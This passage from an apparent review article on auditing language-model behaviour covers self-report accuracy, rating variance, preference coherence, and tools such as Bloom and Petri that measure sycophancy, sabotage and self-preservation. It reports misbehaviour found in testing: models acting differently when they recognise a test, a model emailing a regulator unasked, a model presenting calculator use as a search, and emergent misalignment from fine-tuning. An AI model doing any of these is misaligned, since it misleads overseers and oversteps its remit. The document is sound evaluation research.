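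Perhaps general traits are too vague, and models would predict specific behaviour better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour. In one, a user disputes the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the model must predict how often it will back down in each subject. The table shows the average correlation between several kinds of prediction and the model's measured rates across all nine evaluations.

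| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model is asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Same test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
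| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions made predictions of a model's behaviour more accurate, but asking the model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of every model, and found that they matched its own behaviour only slightly better (0.27) than other models' (0.25). Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

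Models did give more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Models given only a description estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar think models have learned from text how AI assistants usually behave, and use that shared impression to describe themselves.

### Models that describe what they were trained to do

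In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to choose risky lotteries, another to write insecure code, and others to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

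With the smallest possible LoRA adapter, in a single layer, the model trained on lotteries described its behaviour correctly in 100% of answers, and the model trained on insecure code did so in 85%. The models trained on the word game did so in 66% or 56% of answers, depending on the word.

A single steering vector reproduced nearly all of this effect. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and using one to produce the self-description associated with the other worked in only 10% to 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that no general mechanism of self-awareness is involved. A simpler possibility is that one change makes the model both choose risky lotteries and call itself risk-seeking, without the model examining its own behaviour. The model's description of itself would still be informative for an audit.

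*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) extends the finding to a commercial model and to broader changes. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models into this state and back out of it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original or realigned models did, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour in the prompt. The researchers conclude that asking models about themselves can give informative signals about their safety. The result supports this for large changes made by fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the same questions would rank ordinary models correctly.

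Researchers can also train self-prediction directly. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers predicted them better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar found narrower gains when they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models improved only at the kinds of prediction covered in training. The training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before.

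### How both findings can hold

Suppose ten assistants all say they give in to pushback 5% of the time, while their true rates range from 10% to 60%. Their answers don't help rank them. If a developer then fine-tunes one of them to give in 95% of the time, and it now says 80%, its answer correctly indicates the change. Contreras, like Blandfort and Pawar, tested a situation closer to the first, while Betley and colleagues tested one closer to the second.

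Fine-tuning in these experiments pushes a model strongly in one direction, often away from normal assistant behaviour, and the questions are about the behaviour that was trained. Ordinary differences between assistants are smaller and depend more on the situation. Blandfort and Pawar add that a property of a single answer may be present in the network while it produces that answer, but a rate across many conversations is not present in any one of them. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking such rates, so its self-descriptions reflect what assistants in general are like. This account fits the evidence, but none of these experiments tests whether a model can report a habit that emerged by accident in ordinary post-training, as the goblins did.

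### When an auditor can use self-report

Asking a model about itself takes little effort, so self-reports are a sensible way to find leads. If a model reports that it writes insecure code, the auditor can request some code and inspect it. It also helps to ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general, because an answer that stays the same is probably not specific to that model. An admission deserves more attention than a denial because models' self-reports are biased towards flattering answers.

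To use self-report as evidence, an auditor needs to know how often models with a behaviour report it and how often models without it falsely report it. In the insecure-code experiment, the first rate was 85%. Bozoukov and colleagues don't give the second, but when they applied the vector for risky choices, about 20% of answers claimed insecure code, and that figure can serve as a rough substitute. If 100 of 1,000 models write insecure code and the auditor asks each model once, then at these rates about 85 of the 100 would report it, but so would about 180 of the other 900. Only 32% of the models that reported writing insecure code would actually do so, compared with 2% of those that denied it.

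An admission would therefore raise the probability from 10% to 32%, which is enough to justify testing the code but not to report a finding. Asking one model the same question 50 times would not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model with a mistaken description of itself can repeat the mistake every time. These error rates apply only to models that resemble the known cases, and a denial is much weaker evidence if someone may have trained the model not to admit the behaviour.

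## What consistency remains once response bias and prompt effects are removed?

Suppose two models rate the word "party" for social relevance from 1 to 7, and one gives it a 6 and the other a 5. The first model may give higher numbers to everything, its answer may vary from run to run, or it may respond to that particular word differently from the second model. Meyer and colleagues could isolate the first possibility by comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. To separate all three, researchers need every model to rate every item several times.

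### Splitting a rating into four parts

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, write each rating as a sum:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Here y_ijk is the kth rating that model j gives to word i, and μ is the average of all ratings. τ_i is how far models in general rate the word above or below that average, and β_j is the model's overall offset. ι_ij is the model's particular deviation on that word, and ε_ijk is noise, which changes each time the model repeats the rating. The paper's labels can mislead, because "trait" refers to τ_i, the judgement that all the models share, while "idiosyncrasy" refers to ι_ij.

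Take two models, A and B, and two words:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "party" | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| "gravel" | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The average rating of "party" is 1 above the overall mean of 4.5, and A's average rating is 0.5 below that mean. If A had no deviation, it would rate "party" 4.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5. It gives 6, so its deviation is +1. The same calculation gives −1 for A on "gravel", −1 for B on "party" and +1 for B on "gravel".

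With only two models, the deviations are always equal and opposite, so we can't tell from the table which model is the unusual one. B gives both words a 5, and it may give everything a 5. That would be a response bias, but B still has deviations of its own after the offset is subtracted. Subtracting an offset removes a general tendency to answer high or low, but not a tendency to bunch answers in the middle or spread them towards the ends.

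### Ratings of more than 100,000 words

Kriegmair and Wulff had 10 open models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales that psychologists have used with people, such as how pleasant, concrete or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at temperature 1, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

On average, judgements shared by all the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance, model-specific deviations for 16.9%, and offsets and noise for the remaining half or so. The model-specific share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for masculine or feminine associations, so how individual the models are depends heavily on what they are rating.

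Noise can look like individuality because the average of five noisy ratings will rarely match a model's true average. The researchers therefore simulated 100 sets of ratings for each scale with the same word effects, offsets and noise, but no deviations. In the same analysis, deviations appeared to explain less than 0.033% of the variance in the simulated ratings, so noise is not a serious explanation for the observed 16.9%. The simulation did not include bunching, so it doesn't show whether bunching contributed.

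Another of their tests checks whether the deviations come only from models bunching or spreading their ratings. They predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, then made the same prediction from the other models' deviations. A model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as the other models' did, depending on the model. If the deviations came only from bunching and spreading, this ratio should be close to 1. A model that squeezes its ratings towards the middle deviates downwards on words that others rate high and upwards on words that others rate low. The deviations of any other model that squeezes or stretches its ratings would contain the same information, so they would predict nearly as well.

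The ratio doesn't measure how good the predictions were, as a ratio of 2 could mean 40% against 20% or 4% against 2%. Misunderstood words could also explain part of the result. A list of 107,083 words contains many rare ones, and a model that misunderstands a word will probably misrate it on several scales. The resulting pattern would be specific to the model, but it would reflect gaps in its vocabulary.

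The main gap is that each scale was tested with only one prompt. An apparent deviation on "gravel" may depend on the particular combination of model, word and wording. It could disappear if the question were rephrased, just as rephrasing changed many questionnaire answers in the experiments of Tosato and colleagues. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict anything else the model does. For now, the deviations are a very well-measured statistical regularity. The prediction across scales gives some support for calling them a disposition, because it covered words that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

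### Repeating a choice

In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six models a much freer task than giving a rating from 1 to 7. Each model chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions, with the list shuffled every time.

The measure of repeatability was the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two selections share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. The average ranged from 0.08 for Qwen to 0.32 for GPT-5. With 20 elements in each selection, these averages correspond to about 3 shared elements for Qwen and about 10 for GPT-5. Two random selections would share 2 on average.

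One run is a poor guide to the next, even for the most repeatable model. But a model can have stable tendencies even when its individual selections are unpredictable. Under the basic instruction, GPT-5 never chose 77 of the 200 elements, which can't be due to chance.

Jung and colleagues conclude that models typically differed more from one another than a single model did across instructions. In one exception, GPT-4.1's similarity score rose from 0.13 under the basic instruction to 0.25 when the instruction asked for creativity, a much bigger change than the gap between Claude and Gemini under the basic instruction (0.19 and 0.20).

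### Changing the persona

Those instructions were fairly mild. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tested five models with five system prompts, one neutral and the others asking for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. The 25 combinations answered questions from the forum AskReddit and judged which of two anonymous answers was kinder, according to a list of criteria.

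The final scores give more weight to judges that score well themselves. If T_ij is the trust that judge i places in combination j, based on how often it preferred j's answers, then the scores t solve

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

The researchers attribute 79% of the variance in these scores to the persona and 21% to the model. They take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

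However, the 79% is all the variance that differences between the models' averages don't explain, so it includes variance from models responding differently to the same persona. If the rows of the earlier table were two personas instead of two words, the total variance would be 2.25, and the difference between the models' averages would contribute 0.25, or 11%. This method would attribute the other 89% to the persona, but only half of that comes from an effect that both models share. The other half comes from the models' different reactions to the persona. The 21% in the real data may therefore understate how much the choice of model matters.

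The split also depends on which personas the researchers picked, so the 21% figure is not a general constant. Five ways of saying "be helpful" would have given the persona a much smaller share, and a persona told to be cruel would probably have given it a larger one.

The kindness scores also depend on the language models used as judges. If the judges' scores favour one model's style, and that style survives a persona prompt, the method will count it as kindness. Chang and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of seven people, including some of the researchers, for eight models without personas. The average distance between a person's scores and a judge's was 0.3130, against 0.3133 between two people. The published formula for the second figure also counts each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it would be about 0.37, so the judges' scores were slightly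 closer to people's scores than people's scores were to each other. This is reassuring about the judges, but the check was small, with only seven people, and didn't cover the personas.

Changing the questions instead of the persona had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for kindness among five models on all three sets of questions, but GPT-4.1 ranked third on the AskReddit questions and last on the other two sets.

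### From stated beliefs to choices

A consistent pattern in one kind of answer is much more useful to an auditor if it also predicts a different kind. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether the beliefs a model states about a case predict what it chooses to do, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease. In the second, it read a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify someone with a secret hostile role. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result.

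Nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely an event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the model might have to say yes if the probability was above one third, treat a missed event as twice as bad as a false alarm, or treat saying yes as a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3, so the correct answer is the same in all three versions.

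The researchers then assumed that one number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. They modelled each yes-or-no decision as

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β could differ between prompts, but z had to stay the same. They estimated z from a model's statements of probability and used it to predict the model's decisions on new cases. Then they did the reverse. A model whose answers contradicted each other would defeat any such prediction.

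For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Less capable models were much less predictable. They also tended to say yes only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet, an effect that had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models but not necessarily of early ones. Their weaker models were mostly small, so the contrast may reflect capability more than age.

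This result need not contradict the finding that models' descriptions of themselves barely predict their behaviour, because the tasks are quite different. A model uses the same medical record to estimate a patient's risk and then decide about a test, whereas estimating how often it gives in to pushback requires information about its own behaviour across many conversations.

For the same reason, the study shows little about what is specific to any one model. All good models might estimate from a given record that the patient's risk is 40% and then order the test. In the earlier equation, this consistency could come almost entirely from what the models share.

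Beliefs also varied between runs. With two of the models, the researchers generated several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before. An auditor can therefore predict a model's decision better from a belief stated in the same conversation than from one stated in a different conversation. These results cover single decisions about a yes-or-no question and may not carry over to an agent working on a long task.

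### Are models' preferences stable?

The sharpest dispute about consistency concerns what models prefer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and required them to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which they would prefer. It asked each question in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always says "A" appears indifferent. This removes label bias much as balancing forward and reverse items does in a questionnaire.

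They then looked for a utility, a number for how much a model values each outcome, that would explain the choices. They treated the utility of outcome x as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The rate fell below 1% in the largest models, while a model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

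Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers describe such results as "deeply ingrained biases".

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cultural preferences. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models at temperature zero, reversed the order of the answer options, and changed whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also had the models compare cover letters written to express opposite cultural values. They tested four changes of method on six cultural dimensions, and 13 of the 24 effects were significant at the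 1% level. Some of these changes are less trivial than the researchers suggest, since a hiring manager and a job applicant might reasonably read a letter differently.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Language, spelling and punctuation, phrasing, option labels, unrelated text before the question | Option order, number or text replies, scale size, the model's role, reasoning before answering, a neutral option |
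| What they measured | Correlation between the utilities in each version | Mainly the average shift in answers |
| Result | High correlations, in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Shifts often larger than differences between countries |

The two measures can give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose a model rates three items 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and after a change of format it rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The order of preference is unchanged and the correlation is 1, but the average has risen by 0.2, well above the threshold of 0.114. An auditor can ignore this shift when checking which of two policies a model favours, but not when comparing the model's opinions with a country's.

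Mazeika and colleagues found that language models valued lives in different countries unequally. Khan and colleagues found the same when they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They argue that the original result came from how the question was asked.

The neutral option undermines the phrase "deeply ingrained biases", but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Post-training would also encourage the model to say it has no preference about the value of human lives, so the neutral replies may reflect learned politeness more than how the model would choose if it had to. GPT-4o seems inclined to avoid the comparison when it can and to favour certain countries when it can't. The forced-choice result matters if someone uses the model to allocate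 scarce aid, and the neutral result matters if a user asks for the model's opinion.

A model whose preferences are coherent across 500 outcomes may still be unstable on close calls. Nearly any sensible respondent will consistently prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and a list full of such pairs will produce few preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models got larger. Part of what they measured is therefore a shared judgement, and coherence alone is no evidence that a model has values of its own.

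The two studies therefore differ less in their data than in how far they generalise from them. An experiment could test every model on every outcome in several response formats, including one with a neutral option, to separate the part of each model-specific preference that holds in every format from the part that appears in only one. In the four-point version, GPT-4o scores the countries differently, like model A with its 6 and 2, but in the five-point version it gives them all the same score, like model B. Averaging the results would not be enough, because it would suggest a mild preference that GPT-4o shows in neither format.

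## How is the frequency of a behaviour measured?

Most of the experiments so far had models choose from fixed options, which makes their answers easy to count. Sycophancy is harder to count because it appears in open conversation, often over several turns, and someone has to decide whether each conversation contains it. Auditors now use language models for much of this work. One model plays the user and talks to the model under test, called the target, and an LLM judge scores the transcript. Auditors usually report the elicitation rate, which is the share of test conversations in which the judge's score reaches a set threshold.

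### From a definition to a rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that produces elicitation rates in four stages. One example is delusional sycophancy, in which a model "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs" when it should bring the conversation back to reality or offer guidance.

In the understanding stage, a model reads this definition and any example transcripts, then writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it tends to appear. Gupta and colleagues supplied two real examples, both about health. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios meant to draw out the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target. The user might believe that they can communicate telepathically with their pet. In the rollout stage, a model plays this user for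 up to five turns, adapting to the target's replies, and can stop early once the behaviour appears. In the judgment stage, an LLM judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 models on four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and self-preferential bias (a model's tendency to favour itself when acting as a judge). For each combination of model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations. They used Claude Opus 4.1 for all four stages. For delusional sycophancy, Anthropic's announcement gives rates of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.02 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi's rates on the other three behaviours were between 0.42 and 0.74, so a low rate for one behaviour does not imply low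 rates for the others.

A suite's name can also mislead. In the sabotage suite, the system prompt told the target to secretly pursue a harmful side goal. A high rate therefore shows that a model is able and willing to follow such an instruction, but not whether it would sabotage anything unprompted.

### What the rate refers to

A rate of 0.88 does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro encourages delusions in 88% of its conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios in order to produce the behaviour, and few users claim to be telepathic. If w_s is the share of ordinary conversations that are of type s, and r_s is the rate of the behaviour in that type, then

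frequency in ordinary use = Σ_s w_s r_s

Bloom estimates r, the rate of the behaviour, for one group of conversation types, but not w, the share of conversations that are of those types. If one conversation in 10,000 resembled the test scenarios, a rate of 0.88 would add about 9 cases per 100,000 conversations. Even that few cases could be serious, since the users involved may be ill.

The rate also depends on the threshold. If the judge scores 100 conversations and gives ten a 6, eight a 7, seven an 8 or higher, and the rest lower scores, the elicitation rate is 25% with a threshold of 6, 15% with a threshold of 7, and 7% with a threshold of 8. The rate depends just as much on how the behaviour is defined. A looser definition might count a model that politely accepts the telepathy without adding to it. Neither definition would count a model that abandons a correct exam answer under pressure,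 although researchers call that sycophancy too.

Gupta and colleagues measured how several other choices affected self-preferential bias in four Claude models. Adding one example transcript to the seed, the file that configures a suite, raised the rates of bias. Conversations of more than one turn tended to lower them, because the target could take back a biased answer. The ranking of the four models was fairly stable when the number of examples or turns changed, but much less so when the researchers changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased in nearly every configuration.

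The model that plays the user can matter even more. One target had instructions to become increasingly energetic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, this target scored on average only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points higher with the other simulators. A low rate may therefore mean that the simulated user never created the conditions for the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues sensibly ask people to cite the seed along with any rate, because the rate supports a claim about a disposition only under the conditions that the seed produces.

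### Errors by the judge

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging prompts by looking at those models' mistakes.

Rank correlation can be high even if a judge scores every transcript one point too high, which would push every 6 over the threshold. The researchers found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring for clear cases. Repeating the judgment is a weaker check, because a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. When given the same transcript five times, Claude judges almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5 often did.

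Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how a judge's errors distort a rate. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the share of real cases that the judge detects, and q₀ the share of clean transcripts that it correctly passes. The rate the judge reports will tend towards

p = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

When a behaviour is rare, even a good judge can flag mostly false alarms. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of conversations, and the judge detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reported rate will be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%. Nearly three quarters of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

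An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the equation for θ, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example this gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%, the true rate. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak judge makes the correction very unstable. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying them to another. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for a Qwen model and 0.09 for a Gemma model. The 40 transcripts in the Bloom study covered 12 behaviours, about three each, far too few to estimate a judge's error rates on delusional sycophancy alone.

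### How many conversations are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, a suite of 100 conversations can easily miss a behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p in each of n independent conversations, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the rate after n conversations without a single case:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a suite of 100 conversations contains no cases of a behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 2.95%, so the behaviour could still occur in about one conversation in 34. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy comes from three suites, or 300 conversations, which lowers the bound to about 1%.

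An auditor can use the same formula to decide how large a test to run. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the auditor needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 100 conversations, the chance is about 1%.

These figures assume that the conversations are independent, which they are not if several share a scenario. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times and found that some nearly always produced the behaviour and others hardly ever did, so a second run of the same scenario often adds little. If each of k scenarios is run m times, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent conversations is

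n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten conversations in each of ten scenarios, with ρ = 0.5, carry about as much information as 100 / 5.5 ≈ 18 independent ones. If none of them shows the behaviour, the upper bound on its frequency is roughly 15%, instead of the 3% that 100 independent conversations would give. The auditor needs to add scenarios, since more runs of the same ten would barely help when n_eff cannot exceed k/ρ = 20.

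### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to see

The bound of 3/n uses only whether each conversation contained the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a fresh answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions. Researchers can estimate that chance by sampling many answers or, for one exact answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

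Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Results from the statistics of extremes suggest that, for many distributions and large enough n,

ln(1/n) = a Q(n) + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, if the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 1%, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again predicts about 4.6% for the one-in-10,000 prompt, and doing so once more predicts about 13% for the one-in-100,000 prompt.

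In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one exact sentence, so rewordings of the same instructions didn't count. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

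The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This may hold roughly for ordinary users from one month to the next, but an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal violates this assumption. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve, so an unlucky set of test prompts can make the forecast inaccurate. The largest extrapolation the researchers checked was a factor of 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day.

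### Searching for behaviours nobody has named

Bloom needs a definition to start from, but a researcher may not know what to look for. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, searches more broadly. The researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore, and an auditor model talks to the target, invents tools and simulates their results. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge scores each transcript on many dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy.

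Rewinding makes it easier to find a behaviour but harder to estimate its frequency. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor typically explored eight branches when given 235 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing in each of eight independent branches would appear in at least one of them 34% of the time. Petri's average scores are also hard to interpret as frequencies. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that they depend on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly elicit the behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". The scores are more useful for comparing models that faced the same seeds.

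Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, brought the number of seed instructions to 181. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people would regard Petri's results as independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs now develops it with the UK's AI Security Institute. Version 3.0 also connects Petri to Bloom, so an auditor can find a behaviour with Petri and then measure it with Bloom. In *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' current version of Bloom, the judge also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the target showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

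### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A disposition is a tendency under stated conditions, and whether the conversation looks like a test is one such condition. If a model is more careful when it sees signs of a test, the audit measures this more careful behaviour, but the auditor wants to know how the model behaves without those signs. A larger sample doesn't help, because every conversation in it contains the same signs.

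Test awareness may have affected the Bloom results. Only four of the 16 models repeatedly remarked that they might be in a test: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. The three Claude models also had rates at or near zero for delusional sycophancy and sabotage. Their remarks make these low rates less reassuring, but do not prove that awareness caused them. Grok 4 scored between 0.43 and 0.70 on all four behaviours despite its remarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.02 on delusional sycophancy without regularly making such remarks.

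Counting remarks gives only a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also show the target two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. This comparison probably gives something closer to an upper bound on awareness, because a model may spot a test only when asked.

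To make tests more realistic, Petri 2.0 added more detailed seed instructions and a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. In Petri Bloom, according to Meridian Labs, this kind of filter is off by default, so an auditor who wants it has to switch it on.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used a method called critique refinement. The auditor drafts four versions of each message, and a copy of the target model criticises each version twice so that the auditor can improve it. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

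| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These are large relative gains, but all four models could still usually identify the audit. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran targets inside real developer tools, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% but did not reduce how often models remarked on being tested. Combining this setup with critique refinement gave the best win rate for every target.

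When a model behaves differently under more realistic tests, the cause may be a change in the scenarios as well as a change in the model's awareness of being tested. In the refined audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5, but these audits were also longer and subtler, and they strayed further from their seed instructions. Much of GPT-5.5's score in ordinary audits came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after it found documented wrongdoing and had no one to report it to. The refined audits no longer created that situation. Petri 2.0 had a similar problem, because some models overlooked temptations that the researchers had made less obvious. To isolate the effect of awareness, an experiment would have to keep the scenario fixed and change only the signs of a test.

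### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real ChatGPT conversations instead of invented scenarios. They remove the last answer from each conversation and have a new model write a replacement. Because they sample the conversations uniformly, the results directly estimate the frequency in ordinary use, without requiring the weights w_s. The method also removes most signs of a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests.

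Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in real use. Across GPT-5.4 and earlier releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall. But for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

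OpenAI's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay set-up and the live service, which can include how the software samples answers and how the tools respond. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so rare but severe failures still need targeted tests. Outside auditors cannot see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

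## How can an auditor show that two models behave differently?

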